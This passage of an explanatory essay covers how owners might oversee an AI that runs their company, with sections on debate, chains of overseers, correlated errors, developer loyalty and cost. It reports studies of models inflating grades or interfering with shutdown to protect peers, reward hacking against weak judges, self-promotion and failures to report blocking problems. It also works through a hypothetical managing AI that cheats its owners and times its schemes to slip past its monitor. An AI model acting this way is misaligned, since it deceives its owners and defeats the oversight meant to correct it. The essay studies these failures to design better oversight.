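3. They reply to each other for several rounds, and each tries to narrow the dispute to a point on which its opponent is clearly mistaken.
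4. The judge decides who is right, and the winner gets the reward.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the narrowing with a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces through the function to defend it. The critic then disputes a single step, which relies on a shared code library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the program.

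Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Irving and his co-authors proved that, when this holds, a limited judge can get correct answers to problems far beyond its own ability, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models behave this way.

In early experiments, debate helped weaker judges when the debaters knew something that the judge did not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software checked that the quotes were genuine. With debate, weaker AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and people answered 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind,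 2024) tested a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the judge lacked the text, but it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything, as in a logic problem.

Debate was good at revealing hidden evidence to the judge, but it was less clear whether debate helped a judge who already had the evidence and could not understand it. An advisor with full access to the company's records would be in that position.

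### The newest trials

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a copy of that model acting as critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its answer and nobody replies. The scoring gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

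Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The size of the capability gap does not explain which pairings benefited. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while the model it was judging, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. Debate still raised Flash's score as a judge by 14 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was much closer to its debater on the programming problems (59% against 68%), but debate did not raise its score.

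The result depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and whether the judge then checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge often failed to check. Among its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. When a critic spoke, it tended to summarise the argument instead of working on the problem. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the gain in one of them halved when the judge got simpler instructions. But owners could easily test an advisor for both conditions before relying on it.

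A single criticism produced nearly all the benefit. Later rebuttals almost never changed the verdict, and in the programming tests, a second consultant arguing for its own answer did not substitute for a critic. An owner could therefore ask for one good objection to a contract instead of a long debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges. It recruited 507 people for five experiments on technologies that few people know about. Each participant chose between two claims. In the main debate experiment, participants then read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one copy argued alone, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

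The rise is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. Carro and colleagues deliberately selected judges so that about half held a mistaken general belief about the topic, which helps explain why the judges started below 50%. Their accuracy would have risen to 50% even if the debate had only confused them into guessing at random. After reading two frontier-level arguments, they were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

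Owners could get more accurate answers from such judges by asking how sure they are. People who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

Debate did not reliably help AI judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than random guessing. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate, so that the judge has something to learn but can still follow the argument. They did not vary the gap directly, and the stronger AI judges probably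 knew many of the answers already, so they had little to gain.

On a panel of judges, copies of the same model tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not it was right. Discussion slightly lowered the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, from 50.9% to 48.1%, but raised the accuracy of a mixed panel, seven judges drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed judges also had different personas, which may explain some of the difference. Still, an owner who wants a second opinion should probably get it from another developer's model.

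All these debaters were ordinary models following instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker, fixed judge accepted its answer. Working alone, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic could attack each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training with the true answers would have given 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge alone.

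But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting each criticism to 150 words solved the problem, but also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to manipulate the judge unless somebody restrains them. If owners reward an AI for every objection that their advisor accepts, they should expect it to look for the advisor's biases as well as for flaws in the contract.

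### Arguments too complicated to refute

A dishonest debater can also hide the flaw in its argument. Suppose the managing AI defends the supplier's price with a cost model built from 200 linked estimates, one of which is bad. Its opponent can see from the lower rival bids that the conclusion is wrong, but every estimate looks reasonable, so a guess at the bad one has a 1 in 200 chance of being right. If the opponent says only that one of the estimates must be wrong, the judge cannot tell whether that is true, because an opponent could just as easily say the same about a sound cost model with 200 estimates.

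Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it arose during experiments with debate. One remedy is to require the complete argument, written so that the judge could check each step, but then the debaters can no longer settle a large dispute by examining only a small part of it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, which puts the burden on the side that makes the complicated argument. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator estimates the probability of each without having to find the false one. The prover must then pick one of these estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something the judge can check. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

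For the supplier contract, the managing AI would be the prover and its opponent the estimator. The opponent could assign low probabilities to the 200 estimates, and the managing AI would have to show that a particular estimate should have a higher one. If the managing AI had made the cost model so confusing that even it could not do this reliably, it would lose.

The proposal guarantees that an honest prover can win if its argument is *stable* and it can break the argument into smaller claims that it can defend. An argument is stable, roughly, if slightly different probabilities for the smaller claims would not overturn the conclusion. The proposal also guarantees that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable, without needing much more computing power than the prover.

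Stability excludes cases whose conclusions depend on small differences in how likely their claims are to be true. If a case for the contract needs 20 independent claims all to be true, and each is 95% likely, the case has a 36% chance of being right. At 98% each, the chance is 67%, so a difference that nobody could estimate reliably changes the conclusion from probably false to probably true. By contrast, a case that rests on five independent quotes, any three of which are enough to support it, has a 99% chance of being right if each quote is 90% reliable, and still 97% if each is 85% reliable.

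To be safe, the method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. A managing AI with a correct but unstable argument for a purchase would lose unless it could find a more stable one. This is probably tolerable for buying components, but it could block unusual ideas that would have made the owners a lot of money.

The guarantees are theorems about idealised players, and several assumptions may fail in a company. The smaller questions must eventually become simple enough for the judge to answer correctly. Both a true claim and the denial of a false one must have proofs that somebody could check. The estimator must also be able to adapt to the prover's strategy. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined as co-authors corrected it in a July 2026 revision.

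### Judges who have already heard the answer

Debate experiments usually present two answers without saying which one the AI believes. Owners would know the managing AI's answer before they began checking it, because the AI would already have signed the contract. Recchia and colleagues studied whether knowing an AI's answer makes people worse at checking it. They used difficult two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right on exactly 75% of them, and the participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

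In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to an OpenAI model from 2023. They got 71% right, which is less than they would have got by always accepting the AI's answer. Half had first read arguments for both sides. This didn't improve their overall accuracy, but it helped when the AI was wrong, which is when owners need an advisor.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Half of them also got a list of questions, written by the AI, to help them check its answer. That half scored 73%, and the others scored 74%.

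Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two others did very badly, and ten people are too few to conclude much. Still, the result suggests that some good investigators do better when they aren't told what to expect.

The models in these experiments are very old, but people probably still look for support for what they already believe. Other researchers have found similar biases in language models, so an AI advisor may have the same problem. As a simple precaution, the advisor can estimate a fair price from the specification and the sealed bids before it reads the managing AI's explanation.

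These results also raise the standard for oversight. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, a consultant argued for the false claim in half of the sessions, so trusting the consultant was a bad strategy. If a managing AI were honest about 99 contracts in 100, trusting it would look like an excellent strategy, but the advisor would still have to detect the dishonesty about the remaining one.

### Chains of overseers

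The advisor could check the managing AI indirectly, by starting a chain in which each model that proves trustworthy checks a slightly stronger one. Engels and colleagues assumed such a chain in their estimates and also worked out when it would help. In some versions of this idea, each model also trains the next.

Every link has to hold. If the chain has *n* equal steps, more steps make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail. Suppose the managing AI is 800 Elo points ahead of the advisor in general capability, and that skill at both sides of the task rises point for point with general capability. Let *a* be the overseer's advantage when the two sides are equally capable. A chain then succeeds with probability

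*[1/(1 + 10^((800/n − a)/400))]^n*.

| Steps in the chain | Success if the task favours the overseer by 400 points | Success if the task favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Adding steps to a chain of oversight can increase an advantage the overseer already has, but it cannot create one. When the task favours the overseer, four steps are much better than one, but eight are worse than four. When it favours neither side, extra steps only do harm. Engels and colleagues prove this, and find that a single step appears best when the task favours the side being overseen.

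In three of the four games, the best number of steps grew with the capability gap. In Backdoor Code, where added capability favours the model hiding the flaw, two steps were best at moderate gaps and one was best at large gaps.

As with repeated checks, the calculation assumes independent failures, so a blind spot shared by all the models could defeat the whole chain. Recchia and colleagues also question some of the evidence behind the theory. Better judges may have won more debates simply because they knew more of the answers, and this advantage would disappear on questions too hard for every judge. Questions about contracts written by a very capable managing AI may be that hard.

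The best use of a chain of models is probably to vet the other AI systems an owner wants to hire. She could have her advisor test a mid-range model on cases with known answers, then use that model to help test a stronger one. Checking every purchase through four models would cost more and might still give her only a one in three chance of catching a problem.

### Flaws that no advisor can find

In the cases so far, a sufficiently capable advisor could have solved the problem by itself. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2010), by Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge, describes a case in which it could not. The paper is about derivatives, financial products whose payments depend on other assets, such as pools of mortgages.

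Suppose a seller has 1,000 mortgage pools and secretly knows that 100 of them will fail. It makes many bundles of 100 pools each. A bundle pays its buyer unless 20 or more of its pools fail. If the seller fills the bundles at random, each contains ten bad pools on average, and only about one bundle in 1,000 contains 20 or more. The bundles are then very safe, even for a buyer who doesn't know which pools are bad.

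A dishonest seller can make some of the bundles worthless by putting 25 bad pools into each, then spread the rest so that nothing looks unusual. The buyer can see which pools are in each bundle, but not which pools are bad. The only trace of the fraud is that some group of bundles shares a certain set of pools more often than chance would explain. There are about 10¹⁴⁰ possible sets of 100 pools, far too many to try one by one.

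Some methods are faster than trying every set, but computer scientists know of none that works quickly when the rigged group is small enough compared with the whole. The seller doesn't need to search because it chose the group. Arora and his co-authors assume that no such method exists, as most specialists believe, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a seller can rig the bundles in a way that no feasible computation will reveal.

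If the managing AI used the company's spare cash to buy rigged bundles from an ally, neither an equally capable advisor nor a much more capable one would find the flaw. The managing AI would not need to be clever, as long as the ally told it which bundles to buy. A critic in a debate could not find the flaw either, so debate would work only if the rules let the judge reject whatever the seller could not justify.

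The owners can protect themselves with a rule about which products the company may buy. They could ban such bundles, or allow only those filled by public lottery, so that the seller could not choose where the bad pools went. The advisor would then only have to check whether each product was on the permitted list, which a very weak model could do.

### Putting the supplier contract on trial

The supplier contract is a better case for debate, because the company's records contain most of the evidence. Suppose the owners require the managing AI to justify the contract. They pay a rival AI to attack the justification, and their weaker advisor judges the debate. The premium is $6 million a year. The managing AI says that the supplier's faster deliveries save $4 million in storage and that its parts have fewer faults, which saves another $3 million.

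Requiring a justification helps because a managing AI that chose the supplier out of a bias in its training may have no good reason to offer. Once it has given figures, it also cannot change its story when one of them turns out to be wrong. But a capable manager can usually invent a plausible reason, so a justification alone catches mainly carelessness. To avoid believing the manager too readily, the advisor should record its own estimate from the sealed bids before reading the justification.

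The rival AI then looks for mistakes that the advisor would miss. It might notice that the company is storing as much stock as before, so the $4 million saving never happened, or that the managing AI compared the supplier's fault rate with a competitor's worst year. The experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggest that the rival has to be better than the advisor at finding such errors. It may not have to match the managing AI, though it has to be better the more skilfully the managing AI hides its errors. An owner might therefore hire a very capable model for this one task and use a cheaper advisor for everything else.

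The rival can miss what the records don't contain, such as a secret payment from the supplier to the managing AI's operator. If it runs on the same model as the managing AI, the two may share blind spots. It can also attack honest contracts. Suppose the owners pay the rival $300,000 for an attack that the advisor upholds and charge it $50,000 for one that the advisor rejects. The rival then gains on average from any attack whose chance of success, *p*, is above one in seven, because *300,000p* is then more than *50,000(1 − p)*. Raising the charge to $300,000 would discourage attacks with less than an even chance. Neither charge stops the rival from winning with a false but persuasive objection, so the owners should also limit the length of each objection and require it to cite a record for each point.

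The advisor now only has to settle whether the amount of stock in storage fell and which year's faults the managing AI used. It can answer both questions from the warehouse and returns records, without knowing how to run a supply chain. It will still fail if it trusts the rival's account without opening the records, as the weaker judges tended to do in the experiments. An owner can test for this by occasionally giving the advisor a false objection that the records plainly contradict.

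The advisor's task is harder when the managing AI avoids claims that anyone can check. The managing AI might say that the supplier would keep delivering in a crisis and that this reliability is worth $6 million a year. No record can confirm that, and the rival cannot refute it. Or it might submit the cost model with 200 estimates. If the advisor accepts whatever the rival cannot disprove, the managing AI has an incentive to make its justifications vague or complicated. If the advisor instead rejects whatever the managing AI cannot support, as in prover-estimator debate, it will sometimes cancel a contract that was good for the owners.

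For supplies, the second mistake is fairly easy to correct. The company can put the contract out to sealed bids again, and if the favoured supplier is the best choice, it can win by lowering its price or by guaranteeing its delivery times and fault rates in writing. A mistake about an acquisition is harder to correct, because someone else may have bought the target company by the time the owners change their minds.

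## What an equally capable advisor leaves unsolved

If a frontier model runs the company, the simplest way for the owner to get an equally capable advisor is to rent another copy of that model, pay for the same inference compute and give it the company's records. The copy would interpret a complicated contract as well as the managing AI does, but it would also have the same weaknesses.

### When both models miss the same fraud

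Suppose outsiders sometimes send the company false invoices, and the managing AI misses 20% of them. The advisor is equally good, so it also misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4% of the false invoices (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same invoices, both miss 20%, and the advisor catches none that the managing AI missed.

Even two copies of one model would probably not miss exactly the same invoices, because a model's answers vary from run to run and the advisor is looking for fraud while the managing AI is trying to run a business. The overlap depends on the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. If the managing AI misses a share *m* of the invoices and the advisor misses a share *a*, then

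*share that both miss = m·a + ρ·√(m(1 − m)·a(1 − a))*.

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. Pairs of accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

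*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so counting agreements would make all good models look alike. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Among 130 models, the more capable ones still made more similar mistakes.

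These models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across six frontier models, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small model that anyone can download was only 0.07.

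The table applies some of these correlations to the false invoices, assuming that the managing AI misses 20%.

| Advisor | Share it misses | Correlation with the managing AI's errors | Share that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally capable, unrelated errors | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Frontier model from another developer | 20% | 0.56 | 13% |
| Same model, identical errors | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Weaker model | 40% | 0.07 | 9% |
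| Much weaker model | 60% | 0.07 | 13% |

An advisor that misses 40% of the false invoices is more useful here than a frontier model that misses 20%, because it tends to miss different ones from the managing AI. But nobody has measured how much the models' misses overlap on invoices, and checking invoices is a different task from picking the better of two chatbot answers. The calculation also covers only losses that the managing AI is trying to prevent. If the managing AI is cheating, it already knows about the loss, so its ability to catch false invoices doesn't protect the owner.

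### Leniency towards similar models

Similar models may also be too easily convinced by each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' answers to difficult questions were correct. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of those from a large Llama model, made by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

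The pattern remained after Goel and colleagues allowed for the accuracy of the model being judged. They could not show that similarity caused the leniency, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability. But it could do so if a judge without an answer key compares each answer with the one it would have given, and so approves of mistakes it would have made itself. If the managing AI wrongly treats a 3% premium as normal for fast delivery, a copy of it will probably do the same.

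Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge cannot give credit for a correct answer to a question it would have got wrong. An advisor weaker than the managing AI is therefore likely to object to some of that AI's best decisions.

### Loyalty to a developer

An advisor might also protect its developer. If the managing AI spends too much on its developer's other products, an advisor from the same developer could cost that developer money by reporting the overspending.

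Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested for such favouritism with 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They asked 21 models from those companies to discuss the stories, and measured whether each company's models treated their own maker more favourably than expected, given how they treated other companies and how other models treated that maker. On a scale where 1 means total partiality, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

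They could not tell whether the four developers had intended this. Each developer's newest tested model was its least partial, which may mean that developers are fixing the problem or that newer models are better at recognising a test. One forecasting test in *Value Leakage* (2026) also provides evidence against a general bias. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not change their estimates in OpenAI's favour when a post mentioned the company.

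*Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) also found a small bias in product recommendations. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked their own company's products 0.2 places higher than benchmark results justified. The bias can be much stronger when a model acts instead of advising. In tests in *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude wrote code that used Anthropic's tools more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. When the testers said the rival's tool was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. The agents also preferred to appoint their own model as judge, which is a good reason not to let a managing AI choose the owners' advisor.

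An owner can reduce this kind of bias by removing developers' names from the records and from the advisor's instructions. The AI models that graded answers for Finke and Casper were not told who had made the models they were grading, and they showed no favouritism. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that a model favoured the identity it had been given, even a false one, and that this affected its judgement of job candidates and security software. Hiding names would not remove the leniency that Goel and colleagues found, because a judge can recognise a familiar way of thinking without being told whose it is. It also wouldn't work if the advisor had to investigate payments to the developer, because the advisor would then need the name.

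### Models that protect other models

An owner's advisor may have to write a report that gets the managing AI replaced. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested models in roughly this position. They gave a model an ordinary task, such as grading another AI agent's work, where doing the task honestly would lead to the other agent's shutdown. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other agent without being told to, for example by inflating its marks or interfering with the shutdown. They did so more for agents that had been cooperative in the past.

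These results need careful interpretation. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind researchers found that models in earlier experiments schemed to save themselves mainly when their instructions stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the research on protecting other models, told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such language, but that the team did not know why the models acted as they did. The models might have been playing a role, or applying their safety training about harm too broadly.

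*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that models stopped resisting their own shutdown once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. This supports the less alarming explanation that the models had resisted because their instructions were ambiguous. Nobody seems to have established whether equally clear instructions would stop models from protecting one another.

A later replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the tests with five of the models. It confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size, and the rates for one model differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. Four models protected the employee about as much as they had protected the agent. This suggests the models may have been reluctant to harm a colleague rather than loyal to AI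 systems in particular.

An advisor that sympathizes with the managing AI is a problem for the owner, whatever the reason. She can reduce its temptation to protect the managing AI by asking only whether the supplier's price was fair and leaving any decision about replacement to somebody else. She can also keep the advisor from working with the managing AI on other tasks, since past cooperation strengthened the protection. A capable advisor may still guess what will happen after a bad report.

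### The owner cannot check the advisor either

All this would matter less if the owner could tell when her advisor was wrong. But an equally capable advisor closes the gap in capability between the two AI systems while leaving one between the advisor and the owner. If the advisor is a frontier model, that remaining gap is even larger than the one between a weaker advisor and the managing AI.

If the advisor reports nothing wrong, the company may be honest, or the advisor may have missed a problem or found one and kept quiet. The owner can't tell which from the report, since it would look the same in each case. Her impression of the advisor is unlikely to help, given that the people in *Project Deal* did not notice when a weaker agent represented them.

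She could try to train the advisor to serve her, but she would have to do this by approving or correcting work that she only partly understands. Researchers at OpenAI studied an AI version of this problem in Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. *Weak-to-strong generalization* happens when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's answers and ends up better than the supervisor. The experiment had three stages:

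1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it answer new questions. It makes many mistakes.
2. Train a much larger model on the small model's answers, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

Burns and colleagues then calculated the share of the *performance gap recovered*:

*PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score)/(best possible score − supervisor's score)*.

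The best possible score here is the one from stage 3. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the copy, so PGR is 50%. A student that imitated its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of zero.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks using answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. They think this works because a strong model already has much of the ability it needs, so the weaker model only has to show it which task to do. They recovered nearly 80% of the gap by also rewarding GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers when these differed from the weaker model's.

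Students did much worse when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. This task is probably the closest to an owner's problem, since she wants the advisor to learn what she would object to if she understood the contract. Students also began to copy their supervisors' mistakes if training went on too long.

Later work has clarified when the method succeeds. Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small models on 15 tasks. The supervisors averaged 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the students trained on correct answers 86.3%, a PGR of about 46%. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's, so a supervisor that knows different things can teach a stronger model something. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's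 performance that depend on how accurate the supervisor is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns against training the student too long on the supervisor's answers.

None of this shows that an owner can make an advisor loyal. The students in these experiments had no reason to deceive anyone. A student with such a reason could learn what its supervisor approves of and supply that. In the 2026 experiments on training with debate, a model rewarded by a weaker judge learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. Burns and colleagues also point out that future models may be much better at imitating human judgement, including its mistakes, than their models were at imitating a small model.

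### Other developers and mixed panels

An owner who is wary of using a copy of the managing AI as an advisor can use another developer's frontier model instead. This is easy and removes one obvious conflict of interest, but it probably helps less with blind spots, because frontier models' errors are correlated.

She could also hire several advisors. How much this helps depends on how independent their errors are. If *n* advisors have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

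*n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)*

independent advisors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one statement follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be worth fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote on one dataset and better on the other two.

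Kohli's panel consisted mostly of large models that made similar mistakes. Hossain and colleagues mixed six frontier models with five small ones, which raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. More independence did not always produce better verdicts. On a general benchmark, a majority of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a safety dataset, where the frontier models were hardly better than the small ones, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, against 68%. Weaker judges help a vote if they are nearly as accurate as the strong ones, but otherwise they can outvote the judges who are right.

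Instead of taking a majority vote, an owner could investigate every purchase that at least one advisor flags. Suppose she has three weak advisors that each miss 40% of bad purchases. If their errors are unrelated, a majority vote misses 35% of bad purchases, while investigating every flag misses only 6.4%. With a correlation of 0.2, about what Hossain and colleagues found among small models, investigating every flag would miss roughly 12%. But it would also produce more false alarms. If each advisor wrongly flags 1% of honest purchases, the three could raise nearly 300 false alarms among 10,000 purchases, compared with 100 from a single advisor. Someone would have to check these against the records, and the owner should not give that job to a fourth model that accepts every accusation as correct.

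### Testing the advisor

An owner who cannot judge an advisor's work may still be able to rely on an outside tester. The tester could copy a real company's records, plant cases of extraction in the copy, and count how many the advisor finds. The tester knows the answers because it planted them, so it doesn't need to be as capable as the advisor. With 100 planted cases, the margin of error on a detection rate of 80% is about eight percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a good advisor from a poor one.

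The tester can't easily replace planted or otherwise verified cases with another AI's opinion. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, even the best statistical correction can't reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half, so a tester that would need 1,000 would still need at least 500. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against known answers, because a judge that is accurate about one model may be too generous to another.

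Testing for loyalty takes more work. The tester could run cases in which the managing AI comes from the advisor's own developer, then run similar cases that name another developer. Suppose the advisor catches 80% of the cases involving a rival but only 76% of those involving its own developer. The tester would need about 1,700 cases of each kind to have a good chance of detecting this difference. No single owner would notice it from her own reports. Finke and Casper report that the partiality they found was also invisible in normal use and took a large statistical test to detect.

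Testing an advisor has two weaknesses that more cases won't fix. The test covers only schemes that the tester thought of, and the advisor may behave better if it recognises the test. Two of the Claude models in Finke and Casper's study suggested in at least 23 answers that the user might be testing them. Testers could make a test harder to recognise by mixing planted cases into the advisor's ordinary work, if the owner agrees and somebody removes them before they affect a real supplier.

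### When a weaker, independent advisor is better

If the advisor runs on the same model as a managing AI that is trying to cheat, the managing AI might be able to predict whether the advisor would catch a scheme by testing whether it would catch the scheme itself. If it carries out only the 20% of schemes it would miss, and the same model would miss them again on a second look, the advisor catches none of them. With the correlations used earlier, another developer's frontier model would catch about 35% of these schemes, and a weaker model that normally misses 40% of schemes would catch about 53%. The managing AI could rehearse against a copy of the weaker model if it could identify which one the owner used, so the owner should keep the choice secret and change it from time to time.

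Doubts about loyalty can also favour the weaker advisor. An advisor that would catch 80% of cases if loyal, but has a one in four chance of being disloyal and reporting nothing, catches 60% on average. A weaker advisor that is certain to be loyal and catches 65% is better. Repeated checks also make the loyal advisor more useful, while a disloyal one will keep reporting nothing. Nobody knows the real chance of disloyalty, and results from the experiments on models protecting other models varied too much with the setting to provide an estimate.

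The weaker advisor loses its advantage when the work is too hard for it. Suppose it misses 95% of the flaws that the managing AI overlooks in a complicated acquisition. Even if its errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the managing AI's, 19.6% of the flaws will get past both. Using a frontier model from another developer as the advisor would reduce this to 13%. Adding more weak advisors would hardly help, because they would all fail to understand the same acquisition.

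A managing AI that is cheating doesn't need to know which weak models the owner has hired, because it can make the scheme too complicated for any of them to understand. The weaker advisor's independence is therefore most valuable for checking invoices, prices and ownership records, which it can understand. For an acquisition, the owner would do better with a frontier model from another developer, even though she is less likely to know whether it is right.

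## Who pays for an advisor at the frontier

An owner who wants a frontier model as her advisor can usually rent one the same day. Developers charge by the *token*, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, and they charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, puts OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, so the two top models cost 80 times as much per token.

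Even so, reading a company's records is cheap. Suppose each of 10,000 purchases has a 20,000-token file, and the advisor writes 2,000 tokens about it. Reviewing every file once would cost $2,400 a year with Fable 5.2 and $30 with Luna. A fund that loses $60,000 a year to the favoured supplier could afford either.

The price difference starts to matter when the advisor has to investigate by looking for rival quotes, rebuilding the supplier's costs and going back over months of emails. If that takes 100 times as much text, the bill is $240,000 with Fable 5.2 and $3,000 with Luna. Both figures are based only on price per token. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) points out that models can split the same document into different numbers of tokens, and that a cheap answer may not do the job properly.

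An advisor can also cost less per token than a managing AI that runs on the same model, because its work can wait. TecAdmin lists a 50% discount on Fable 5.2 for work that customers submit in batches, and a fast mode at double the normal price. A managing AI that needed instant answers would cost four times as much per token as an advisor that worked overnight.

Another way to save money is to have a cheap model do most of the reading. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Meta built Muse Ember for this kind of repetitive work while a bigger model plans. If Luna investigated every purchase and Fable 5.2 re-examined only the 110 that Luna flagged, the total cost would be under $6,000. But Fable 5.2 would never see the tainted purchases that Luna cleared.

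Even the most expensive advisor may not disclose problems with its work. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports that in two of OpenAI's tests, its newest models were more likely than their predecessors to fail to report problems that blocked their work, such as a missing file. An advisor that does this could approve a contract without telling the owner that it hadn't opened the invoices. An owner could test for this by deliberately leaving out a file and checking whether the advisor reports it missing.

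### Models that owners cannot rent

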